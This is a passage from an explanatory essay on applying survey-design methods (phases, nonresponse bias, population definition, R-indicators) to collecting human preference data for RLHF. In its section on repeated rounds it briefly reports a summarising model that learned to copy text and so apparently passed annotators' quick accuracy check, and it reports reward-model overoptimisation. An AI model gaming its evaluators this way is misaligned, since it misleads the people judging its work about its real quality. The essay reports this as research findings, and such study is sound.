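# Lessons from responsive survey design for collecting human preference data in rounds

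## Background: responsive surveys and preference data collected in rounds

In responsive survey design, researchers run a survey in phases. They track costs and signs of error as data come in, and use them to decide how to collect the rest. The approach took shape in the United States in the early 2000s, when households were becoming harder and more expensive to interview.

Developers of AI language models also collect data from people in stages. They show people two responses from a model and ask which is better, train the model to give more of the kind of response people choose, and then ask again about the retrained model's responses. Each cycle is a round, each judgement is a comparison, and anyone who makes one is an annotator, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. Annotators stand in for a larger group, the target population, whose preferences the data should represent.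 Survey researchers have decades of experience with unrepresentative samples and with correcting them while a survey is still running. Some of that experience should carry over to preference data, but some may not, because each round's questions come from a model that earlier answers have shaped.

### Why surveys change course during collection

*Responsive design for household surveys* (Groves and Heeringa, 2006) describes the traditional approach, in which designers fix and standardise everything in advance, field staff carry out the plan, and analysts take the design as given. This works when designers can predict the survey's cost and the size of its errors. By the early 2000s that had become difficult. People were more reluctant to take part, so each interview took more effort, and surveys ran over budget or missed their targets.

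Response rates have continued to fall. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, had a response rate of around 95% when Groves and Heeringa wrote. It dropped to 70.2% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020 and fell below 70% in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). After the 2025 government shutdown it was 64%, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates* lists the main reasons as privacy concerns, trouble making contact, and people being unavailable once an interviewer reaches them. In *Science and survey management*, Tourangeau (2021) traced falling response and rising costs in the United States back to the 1970s, found the same pattern across the developed world, and acknowledged that survey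 researchers do not really know why it happened.

A low response rate biases an estimate only when the people who respond differ from those who do not on what the survey measures. This error is called nonresponse bias. Brookings has found little sign of it so far in the main US economic statistics, with one exception. Since 2020, nonresponse in the CPS has been correlated with income, which pushed income estimates up until the Census Bureau issued new weights.

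At first many survey managers improvised. Wagner (2013), in *What is responsive design*, described a typical case in which a survey is missing its targets, so somebody raises the payment to respondents. This change is unplanned and impossible to replicate, and it may well waste money. Computers made a more orderly approach possible. Once interviewers carried laptops and a central system managed their cases, survey organisations could see every night how many calls each household had received, how each call had ended and how many hours interviewers had spent driving. Survey methodologists call such data about the collection process paradata. Couper and Wagner, in *Using Paradata and Responsive Design to Manage Survey Nonresponse*, regard computer-based case management as a key catalyst for the developments that followed.

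### The four steps of responsive design

Groves and Heeringa define a responsive design by what its designers do:

1. Before the survey starts, they identify a set of design features that might affect its costs and errors.
2. They choose indicators of those costs and errors, and monitor them during the first phase.
3. They alter the features in later phases, following decision rules that trade cost against error.
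4. They combine the data from all phases into a single estimate.

A phase here is a period in which the protocol stays the same, meaning that researchers sample from the same list, recruit people in the same way and ask questions in the same way. Under each protocol, more effort eventually stops changing the estimates. Groves and Heeringa call this point phase capacity.

Their clearest example of the first three steps is a national survey of mental disorders, the National Comorbidity Survey Replication. Its designers did not know whether to interview one adult per household or two, so in the first phase they selected a second adult in a random quarter of the households that had at least two. The second interview took an average of 4.7 calls, compared with 7.2 for a household's only respondent. But because people who live together resemble each other, the researchers estimated that the two-adult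 design raised the variance of the prevalence estimates from these households by 10 to 15%. The budget was on target, so they decided not to extend the two-adult design.

The fourth step usually needs weights. Suppose the researchers give up on half of the remaining nonrespondents, chosen at random, and spend the savings on a better offer to the other half. Each person who then responds has to count twice, once for themselves and once for someone who was dropped.

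For a change made partway through a survey to count as responsive design, Couper and Wagner require monitoring, a statistical basis for the decision, a targeted subset of people, documentation, and an evaluation afterwards. They exclude raising the payment as a last resort for everyone who has not yet responded. Another of Groves and Heeringa's examples, the Chicago Mind and Body Survey, comes close to what Couper and Wagner exclude. Researchers first raised the payment from $60 to $100 for a selected subsample, and interviewer hours per completed interview fell from 19.2 to 15.4. They then offered $150 to everyone who remained.

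The US National Center for Health Statistics has run the National Survey of Family Growth (NSFG), which covers fertility, contraception and family life, for half a century (Hagen, *Understanding Fertility and Families for 50 Years*, 2023). Groves and Heeringa used its sixth cycle, in 2002 and 2003, as their main example of responsive design, and the survey still runs in phases.

That sixth cycle had reached a response rate of about 64% after two phases and eleven months. For the last month, the researchers pursued only a subsample of the remaining cases, sent their most productive interviewers, and offered more money. About 40% of the subsample took part. Because the subsample represented all of the 36% who had not yet responded, the overall rate rose to between 78 and 79%. Response rates also became more even across the survey's 18 age, sex and ethnic groups, which Groves and Heeringa took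 as indirect evidence of lower bias.

Response rates are now much lower. Peytchev, Cooney and Lewis (2026), in *2022-2023 National Survey of Family Growth (NSFG)*, reported an overall response rate of 26.8%. Each 16-week quarter of that survey had three phases. The first used only the web, the second added interviewers, and the third offered higher payments to a subsample of people who had not yet responded. *Declining Response Rates and Emerging Challenges for Studying Sexual and Reproductive Health* reports that the rate has fallen by nearly forty percentage points since 2017–2019, a period in which the survey also moved mostly online. Responsive design has not reversed the decline. Tourangeau reviewed experiments on responsive and adaptive designs and concluded that they can bring modest gains in representativeness or modest savings, but can also backfire.

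### Responsive and adaptive design

Survey researchers use the terms "responsive design" and "adaptive design" loosely. In a responsive design, researchers collect data in phases and choose the protocol for each new phase based on what they learned in earlier ones. In an adaptive design, they use different protocols or amounts of effort for different people, following rules based on what they know about each person. For example, they might send a web questionnaire to people who are likely to respond anyway, and an interviewer to people who are not.

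Training slides from the University of Michigan (2019) distinguish adaptive from responsive design by how much researchers know at the start. If they have detailed information about the sample members, they can form subgroups and assign protocols in advance. Otherwise, they may need to learn about the subgroups during the survey. Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten treat responsive design as the special case of adaptive design in which researchers use randomised comparisons during collection to find out which treatments work. Couper and Wagner place both on one continuum, from a single protocol for everyone to a sequence of treatments tailored to each person, and consider the terms interchangeable. The distinction is still worth keeping for preference data, because changing the protocol for a whole round and pursuing particular annotators are different decisions with different costs.

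### One round of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people are predicted to prefer. A round starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators wrote the prompts themselves. They asked for help with any text-based task, saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

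Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, which reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

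$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that the annotator chooses A. If the annotator does choose A, the reward model's loss is small (minus the logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31). If the annotator chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the rewards more strongly, moving them towards each other. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards settle where they predict the choices best. This procedure becomes ordinary logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

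They also stress that comparisons reveal only differences. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a reward has no meaning on its own. The formula also doesn't explain why the figure is 73%. Every annotator might lean mildly towards A, or 73% of them might strongly want A and the rest strongly want B. If the share who strongly want B is larger in the target population than among the annotators, the reward model will be wrong about the population even if it predicts its annotators accurately. Bai and colleagues qualified their own results in this way, saying that people will prefer the trained model at the predicted rate if the annotators represent them well. At one point in that project, roughly 20 annotators accounted for about 80% of the data.

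In the last step the developers retrain the main model. It generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \lambda D$$

Here $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Bai and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.001, and $D$ typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 on a scale where a difference of 1 means a 73% preference. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A language model had written 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts in this step.

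### Why developers repeat the round

One round is rarely enough, because retraining shifts the model's responses away from those the annotators judged. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave this as their reason for collecting new comparisons throughout training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A reward model fitted to the original model's responses must score the retrained model's responses, which may look quite different, and nobody has checked its scores on these new responses.

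Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI retrained their reward model 19 times during a single training run. This seems to have helped with summarising text. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries to those from a version without retraining for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, when each version used 60,000 human judgements (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Retraining made no difference for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. The researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs.

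Three years later, Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week for five weeks. They had noticed that the reward model was least reliable for the highest-scoring responses, where it had little training data. Further training would push the main model into that range and risk overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real preference for the responses falls. They therefore had annotators compare responses from the best current model, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained again. To check that the gain did not come merely from having more data, they trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the initial model, while the other mixed comparisons from early, middle and late models in equal parts. Annotators clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

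This is good evidence that repeated rounds produce a model that annotators like better, but weaker evidence that other people would like it better, because the people who judged the result came from the same pool as the people who trained it. Ziegler and colleagues called that kind of evaluation "perilous". Their own summarising model copied 71% of its sentences whole for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that some annotators had been checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to pass that test. Data went straight into training, so nobody caught the habit in time.

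They concluded that comparisons should be collected in batches, which brings RLHF much closer to survey phases. Researchers freeze the model, gather a batch of comparisons, check it, fit the reward model, and retrain the main model before starting the next batch.

### How developers collect preference data in 2026

Collecting preference data in batches is now common, but little else about the practice is public. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The balance of human and AI-generated comparisons used to train the latest models is also unknown. Many new projects skip human data because of its cost.

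Lambert describes how developers buy preference data. A developer signs a contract with a specialised company, agrees on long written instructions, and receives comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. The developer uses the early batches for calibration and can expect to discard more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model, but sometimes they do not, and the team goes on collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Data companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, which leaves less room to change the protocol than one might expect from weekly deliveries. A developer who wants to be able to change it in week four should write that option into the contract.

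Most annotators for popular models are professionals. Companies also show pairs of responses to ordinary users and record which one they pick, sometimes to train models and sometimes only to evaluate them.

With collection organised this way, most survey terms have a counterpart:

| Survey term | Counterpart in preference collection | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people whose preferences the data should represent | Well, once the developer names them |
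| Respondent | Annotator | Fairly well; one annotator may supply thousands of answers |
| Question | A prompt with two responses | Badly; a model writes the responses |
| Phase | Round | Well, if collection runs in batches |
| Protocol | Recruitment, payment, interface and choice of comparisons | Well |
| Paradata | Response times, skipped tasks, dropouts | Well |
| Nonresponse bias | Error from annotators preferring different responses than the people who never took part | Well, but harder to measure without a list of those invited |
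| Estimate | The reward model's scores | Loosely; the scores go on to train another model |

The most important mismatch between surveys and preference data is in the questions. A survey's questions generally stay the same across phases. Someone who answers the NSFG in the last phase of a quarter gets essentially the same questionnaire as someone who answered in the first, and the quantity of interest, such as the share of women using contraception, does not depend on what earlier respondents said. Groves and Heeringa can therefore combine their phases, because each reaches different people but measures the same thing. Even in surveys, whom a phase reaches and what it measures are not completely separate. In the mental health survey, second adults reported a history of major depression more often than first adults in the same households (16.1% against 13.4%), and the researchers had worried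 beforehand that one interview might influence the next.

In RLHF, the dependence between rounds is part of the method. Suppose the first round's annotators prefer long, agreeable responses. The retrained model then produces such responses, and the second round's annotators choose between two of them. Much of the target population might have preferred a short, blunt response, but annotators no longer see one, so further comparisons cannot reveal that preference, even if the second round's annotators represent the population perfectly. Bai and colleagues knew that RLHF narrows the range of a model's responses, and partly countered this by showing annotators several versions of the model at once.

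Retraining may also change the annotators. When Bai and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison between models, the differences in score were smaller. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that the pool of annotators had changed, and that its members had by then spent most of their time with better models and might have come to expect more. If a model is widely used, the target population's expectations could change in the same way, and its preferences would then differ somewhat from those the first round set out to measure.

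## Defining the target population, the quantity to estimate and the costs

Before survey researchers can list the design features that might affect cost and error, they have to know what quantity they are estimating and for which population. A survey's sponsor usually specifies both in one sentence, for example by asking for the share of a country's women who use contraception. Developers of AI models often specify neither, and waiting does them more harm, because a developer who chooses a population in the third round starts with a model already trained for a different one.

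### What annotators are for

The right population depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the "extension" role, they apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff could handle. In the "evidence" role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the "authority" role, they decide as a representative group how the system should behave, and the developer accepts their decision even when it disagrees.

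Each role needs a different procedure. If annotators extend the staff's judgement, the developer should hire people who agree with the staff, test them against the staff's answers and treat disagreement as noise. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If annotators are meant to show what a community thinks, the same filter removes people the developer needs to hear from. Coyne places Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic in the evidence role, because they let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them on agreement.

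A developer who wants a model to stay close to a population's values needs annotators to serve either as evidence of community opinion or as an authority. The role of authority is harder to fill. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative group of annotators and a developer that has agreed to be bound by the group's judgments.

Coyne recommends collecting annotations separately for each type of question. The company could settle matters of style, a representative group could decide how the model handles political controversy, community opinion could define offensiveness, and people with the relevant knowledge could check facts. This costs more than a single pipeline, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict.

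### Candidate populations

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) brought survey methodology to the attention of AI researchers but left for later work the question of whether the population is the people who use a model or the people it affects. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, still listed this question as open.

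Current users are an obvious choice of target population because they use the responses every day and a company can reach them inside its own product. But the model partly determines who they are. If people who dislike long-winded responses stop using the product, the remaining users will approve of such responses more than the previous round's users did. Approval could then rise from round to round without anyone changing their mind.

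The adults of a named country are a more stable group. The census publishes their age, sex and education, so a developer can check its annotators against known figures. They also have the best claim to decide how a widely used model should treat political questions. But many of them may never have used a chatbot, and people without a settled opinion tend to form one on the spot from whatever clues they find in the question.

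The people affected by a model are a wider group still. They include the job applicant whose letter an employer's model summarises and the neighbour a user asks about. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter give the example of anti-gay tweets, which a straight majority may rate as safe although they harm gay people. Nobody has a list of everyone affected to sample from, but a developer can name the groups most exposed to a particular harm and recruit extra annotators from them.

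Experts are the right choice when an answer can be wrong. Eckman and colleagues say in their course that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks, and Coyne agrees wherever a standard exists independently of anyone's opinion. But one response often raises questions of both fact and opinion. A reply about cancer treatment contains doses, which doctors should check, but patients may disagree with doctors about how blunt it should be about the prognosis. If doctors simply choose the better response, they decide how blunt it should be as well as whether the doses are right.

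For a general-purpose assistant, the safest default target population is probably the adults of named countries, with experts judging accuracy separately. The definition should also specify languages, and it should include a date because people's expectations of AI models change.

Covering the range of people within each country may matter more than which countries are included. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four responses to each. Three responses deliberately expressed different values, and the fourth was an AI model's default. Preferences varied widely within each country but differed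 little between countries.

That similarity has limits, because the prompts were not political and the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the default response. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The language of the responses may explain some of this large difference.

### Majority, share or distribution

Once the population is fixed, a developer still has to decide what to estimate about it. For a given comparison, it could estimate which response most people prefer, what share of people prefer each one, or how that share differs between subgroups. If subgroup $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the population and a fraction $p_g$ of its members prefer response A, the population share is

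$$p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

The majority choice is A if $p$ is above one half and B if it is below. The distribution by subgroup consists of a separate $p_g$ for each subgroup.

Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Response A offers comfort through faith, and response B is secular. Suppose that 40% of the population is religious, that 90% of religious people prefer A, and that 20% of everyone else does. The population share preferring A is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each quantity into a different target for the reward model:

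| Quantity | Target | Reward of A minus reward of B | If half the annotators were religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | B | As far below zero as training allows | Changes to A |
| Population share | 48% prefer A | −0.08 | 55% prefer A (+0.20) |
| Distribution by subgroup | 90% of religious people and 20% of others prefer A | +2.20 and −1.39 | No change |

The last column shows how much each quantity depends on recruiting the right mix of people. If the sample has a few too many religious annotators, the majority choice flips and the share moves by seven points, but the subgroup figures don't change. Subgroup figures cost more to estimate, however, because small groups need extra annotators. A group that makes up 5% of the population contributes only 50 people to a sample of 1,000, and a share estimated from 50 people can easily be off by 14 points.

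Even if the reward model captures the split in preferences accurately, the main model may not reproduce it. If training fully maximised the total reward $r - \lambda D$, it would multiply the starting model's ratio of A to B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a $\lambda$ of 1 reproduces the 48–52 split. With the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the multiplier is $e^{-80}$, and the model would almost never give the religious response. Real training stops well short of that point, but it shifts the model in the same direction. In any case, giving a religious response to a random 48% of grieving users would serve few of them well. With subgroup figures, a developer can at least train the model to take account of what users have said about themselves.

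The way a developer combines answers can unintentionally change the quantity being estimated. If each comparison goes to one randomly chosen member of the population and the reward model trains on the raw answers, it learns the share of people who prefer each answer, pooled over similar comparisons. According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, AI researchers often collect about three labels per item instead. If the developer then keeps only the majority answer, a view held by 20% of people wins about 10% of the time, which roughly halves its weight in the data. Coyne considers majority votes inappropriate for estimating what a community prefers. They are more defensible when annotators act as an authority, because people who lose one vote can win the next. However, a permanent minority may lose nearly every vote.

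Estimating the share accurately for every comparison would be very expensive, because even ten annotators per comparison leave a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter think this matters less than it would in a survey, since the purpose is to learn a pattern that predicts answers to new items. The dataset as a whole needs to reflect the population's views.

### Total survey error in preference data

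Survey methodologists list everything that can separate an estimate from the truth under the heading of total survey error. They usually measure it as the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

More data reduces only the variance. Suppose the annotators' preferences differ from the population's by 5 percentage points. With 100 independent answers, the standard error is also about 5 points, and together they give a typical error of 7.1 points. With 10,000 answers, the typical error is still 5.0 points.

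Coverage error comes from people who had no chance of taking part. In preference collection, these are people who aren't on the annotation platform or don't speak its language. Eckman and colleagues point out in their position paper that 22% of InstructGPT's annotators were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. That would be a serious coverage problem if the target population were American adults.

Sampling error arises because researchers question only some of the people they could have reached. They can calculate the size of this error if the sample is random. Annotators mostly volunteer, so nobody knows what chance each person had of being included, and the usual margins of error are only a rough guide. Annotators also choose how much work to do. In Community Alignment, the preference dataset released by Zhang and colleagues, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest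 completed 249. Unless the developer caps or reweights contributions, the busiest annotator counts almost ten times as much as the median one.

Nonresponse bias affects labelling the same way it affects surveys. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. Such a person is more likely to accept a job labelling photos of bike lanes, and more likely to see violations in them. They suggest recruiting a wider range of people, training annotators to judge alike, or weighting the answers. Training makes sense for photos of bike lanes, but in preference data it would erase the differences the developer is trying to measure.

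Measurement error is the gap between a person's answer and their actual view. Tired respondents take shortcuts, and tired annotators presumably do too. The talk *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, 2025) described an experiment in which annotators checked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When the two questions appeared on separate screens instead of together, the share of tweets marked offensive rose from 52% to 59%, and the share marked as hate speech rose from 27% to 30%. Another study found that annotators flagged fewer tweets later in a session. These were yes-or-no labels, so the effects on comparisons may differ in size.

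Validity concerns whether the question measures what the researchers want to measure. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators, for instance, may have judged accuracy when the researchers wanted a judgment of overall quality. Coyne sees a similar risk in InstructGPT's instruction to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because annotators could apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

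Labelling adds a problem with no exact survey equivalent, which Eckman and colleagues call missing instances. For example, Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote their ready-made prompts to avoid politics and physical health, among other subjects. Preferences on those subjects could therefore be learned only from prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

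When two annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. A developer needs to remove the mistakes and keep the differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted the models that survey researchers use for measurement error to this problem. They treat the answer that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the product of several parts:

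$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the population's shared reading of the item and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's stable departure from it. The other terms are error. $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is a habit the annotator brings to every item, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is noise from a particular occasion, such as fatigue. If $\delta_{ij}$ is close to zero for everyone, the item has a single correct answer and disagreement is error, but if it is large, combining everyone's answers into one discards real differences.

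To separate these parts, researchers need people to judge the same items more than once. Chew and colleagues used the VariErr dataset, in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also explained each label they gave. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

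When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, most of the structured variation lay between items, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, nearly all the structured variation lay between annotators, and ambiguous items had lower odds of an error (0.68 times). Annotators therefore tended to stand by their readings of unclear sentences. The researchers concluded that the task fits the view that people hold different but coherent interpretations.

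The evidence is more mixed than that. In their final test, the researchers modelled whether one annotator would accept another's label. They had said beforehand that individual interpretations would produce large variation between label writers and between writer-judge pairs, relative to the variation between items. The variation was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers. It was largest for judges, at 1.16, but that may mean only that some people are stricter than others. With four annotators, the figures for writers, judges and pairs are all imprecise. The ninefold effect is also partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

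The design is more useful to developers than this result. Developers could use it to investigate the 73% preference for A in the Bradley–Terry example. If everyone leans mildly towards A, and a person's second answer is independent of their first, only about 61% will choose the same response when asked again. If annotators hold firm, opposing views, nearly everyone will repeat their choice. A developer can therefore learn a lot by showing the same people a small random share of comparisons again some weeks later, when they are unlikely to remember their first answers.

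### How recent projects chose their people

Recent public projects have tried harder than earlier ones to state a population, with partial success. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples meant to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. They also linked each rating to the rater's profile, so later users can regroup the ratings.

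Zhang and colleagues set a more specific target for Community Alignment. They wanted annotators who matched the users of generative AI in each of their five countries by age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave a data company target figures for each. The company recruited 3,603 people, who made 233,319 comparisons, but the make-up of the group was far from the target. Zhang and colleagues then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, though not on education. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, so even the Hindi and Portuguese data leave out people who speak no English.

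Their quality checks are a good model for preference data. Annotators completed ten practice tasks, with occasional attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed anyone who failed two tests or repeatedly gave poor explanations, more than 350 people in all. Attention tests catch carelessness without penalising unusual opinions. Judging people by their written explanations is riskier, because annotators had to write in English and the check may have favoured the better educated.

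The same team's YouGov survey shows that representative recruitment is possible on a large scale. Its 15,000 participants made about 300,000 choices, more than Community Alignment contains. But these choices covered only 60 prompts, in single exchanges, which is far too narrow a range for training a reward model. The survey would work better as a benchmark for checking the annotators.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that used people's rankings to revise the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses according to the Spec. OpenAI called this global input but did not name a population that the participants were sampled from,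 so it is hard to say whose agreement the 80% measures. The company acknowledged that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias. After internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals and set others aside, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence while OpenAI kept the authority.

### A cost and error plan

A developer can put these decisions on one page before signing a contract. Each cost should be meant to reduce a particular error, and the plan should record what the developer decided about it.

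| Cost | Error it reduces | Decide before the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | | |
| Defining the population and finding benchmark figures | Coverage, nonresponse | Countries, ages, languages and date |
| Writing, translating and piloting the instructions | Validity, measurement | Whose standard annotators should apply |
| Preparing prompts and the interface | Missing instances, measurement | Subjects to include; random order |
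| **Per person** | | |
| Recruiting and screening | Coverage, nonresponse | Target numbers for each group |
| Profile questionnaire | Nonresponse | Traits likely to affect both joining and choosing |
| Practice tasks and attention tests | Measurement | Rules for removal that ignore opinions |
| **Per comparison** | | |
| Annotators' time and generating responses | Sampling | Maximum number per person |
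| Repeats and extra annotators | Measurement | Share of comparisons to repeat |
| Auditing written explanations | Measurement, validity | Share to audit |

The balance between per-person and per-comparison costs determines how much work to ask of each annotator. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $n$ the number of people, $m$ the number of comparisons each person makes, $c_p$ the cost per person and $c_c$ the cost per comparison, the total is

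$$C = F + n\,(c_p + m\,c_c)$$

One person's answers resemble each other, so a second comparison from the same annotator adds less information than one from somebody new. If $h$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, a standard result from survey sampling gives the number of comparisons per person that minimises the variance for a given budget:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_c} \cdot \frac{1-h}{h}}$$

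Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At $40 an hour, a three-minute comparison costs $2 in pay. Paying one person for ten practice conversations, with three comparisons in each, costs $60, and recruitment might add $20, for a total of $80 per person. If the developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two responses, and $h$ is 0.05, the best $m$ is about 28.

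At 28 comparisons per person, $100,000 after fixed costs buys about 20,600 comparisons from 735 people, which are as informative as 8,800 independent answers. Asking for 200 comparisons each would buy twice as many, about 41,600, but from only 208 people, and they would be as informative as just 3,800 independent answers. A reward model also needs a wide range of prompts, which is a reason to ask each person for somewhat more than 28. Since nobody knows $h$ in advance, the developer should set a low limit per person for the first batch, estimate $h$ from the answers and adjust the limit before ordering more.

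## Measuring how far the annotators are from the population

A developer has no answers from people who never joined the annotator pool. Survey researchers deal with this problem by measuring how unevenly different kinds of people take part. From that they can work out how large the nonresponse bias might be without knowing what the missing people would have said.

### How uneven participation becomes bias

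Suppose a target population consists of two equally large groups, one keen to take part and one reluctant. A developer invites 5,000 people from each to judge two replies, one cautious and one encouraging, to a user who is thinking of lending money to a brother. In the keen group, 10% of people accept the invitation and 40% prefer the cautious reply. In the reluctant group, 4% accept and 70% prefer the cautious reply.

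In the population, 55% prefer the cautious reply. The developer hears from 500 keen people, of whom 200 prefer it, and 200 reluctant people, of whom 140 do, for a total of 340 out of 700, or 48.6%. So the majority label flips to the encouraging reply, although every annotator answered honestly. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same 48.6%.

To get a general formula, let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s participation propensity, the probability that they take part, and let $y_i$ be 1 if they prefer the cautious reply and 0 if they don't. Someone with a propensity of 10% turns up in the data two and a half times as often as someone with 4%, so the average answer among participants is roughly the average of $\pi_i y_i$ divided by the average propensity $\bar\pi$. Subtracting the population average $\bar y$ gives the bias:

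$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\overline{\pi y}}{\bar\pi} - \bar y = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar\pi} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\pi, y)\, S_\pi\, S_y}{\bar\pi}$$

Here $S_\pi$ and $S_y$ are the standard deviations of the propensities and the answers. In the example, the correlation is −0.302, $S_\pi$ is 0.03, $S_y$ is 0.497 and the mean propensity is 0.07. The bias is therefore −0.302 × 0.03 × 0.497 / 0.07, or −6.4 percentage points.

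The mean and spread of the propensities depend on the pool, but the correlation and $S_y$ depend on what the annotators are judging. If both groups liked the cautious reply equally, the correlation would be zero and the same 700 people would give an unbiased answer. Tourangeau likewise argues that nonresponse bias is a property of each survey estimate, not of the survey as a whole. A dataset of 20,000 comparisons can therefore have 20,000 different biases, which no single number can describe, though one can give an upper limit on their size.

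### The R-indicator and the coefficient of variation

The best-known measure of uneven participation is the R-indicator, which Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, defined as

$$R = 1 - 2S_\pi$$

R is 1 if everyone is equally likely to take part, and 0 if half the population is certain to take part and the other half is certain not to. In the running example, R is 1 − 2 × 0.03, or 0.94, even though the pool reversed a majority. The survey-weighting software described in *weightflow* (2026) reports R automatically, and its documentation describes values near 1 as a sign of lower bias risk.

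R is high here mainly because participation is low. When hardly anyone takes part, propensities are nearly all close to zero and cannot differ much. Schouten and colleagues noted that below 50% participation, the lowest possible R rises as participation falls. The minimum is 0.49 at 7% participation and 0.95 at 0.07%, even if the same few people always accept and nobody else ever does.

Dividing by the mean propensity solves the problem. The result is the coefficient of variation:

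$$CV = \frac{S_\pi}{\bar\pi}$$

In the example, the CV is 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. This ratio is also part of the bias formula, so the bias equals the correlation times the CV times $S_y$. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and $S_y$ cannot exceed 0.5 for a choice between two replies, so the bias cannot exceed half the CV, which is 21 points in the example. The bias would reach that limit if everyone in one group preferred the cautious reply and nobody in the other did.

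Scaling both groups' participation up or down changes R a great deal but leaves the bias alone:

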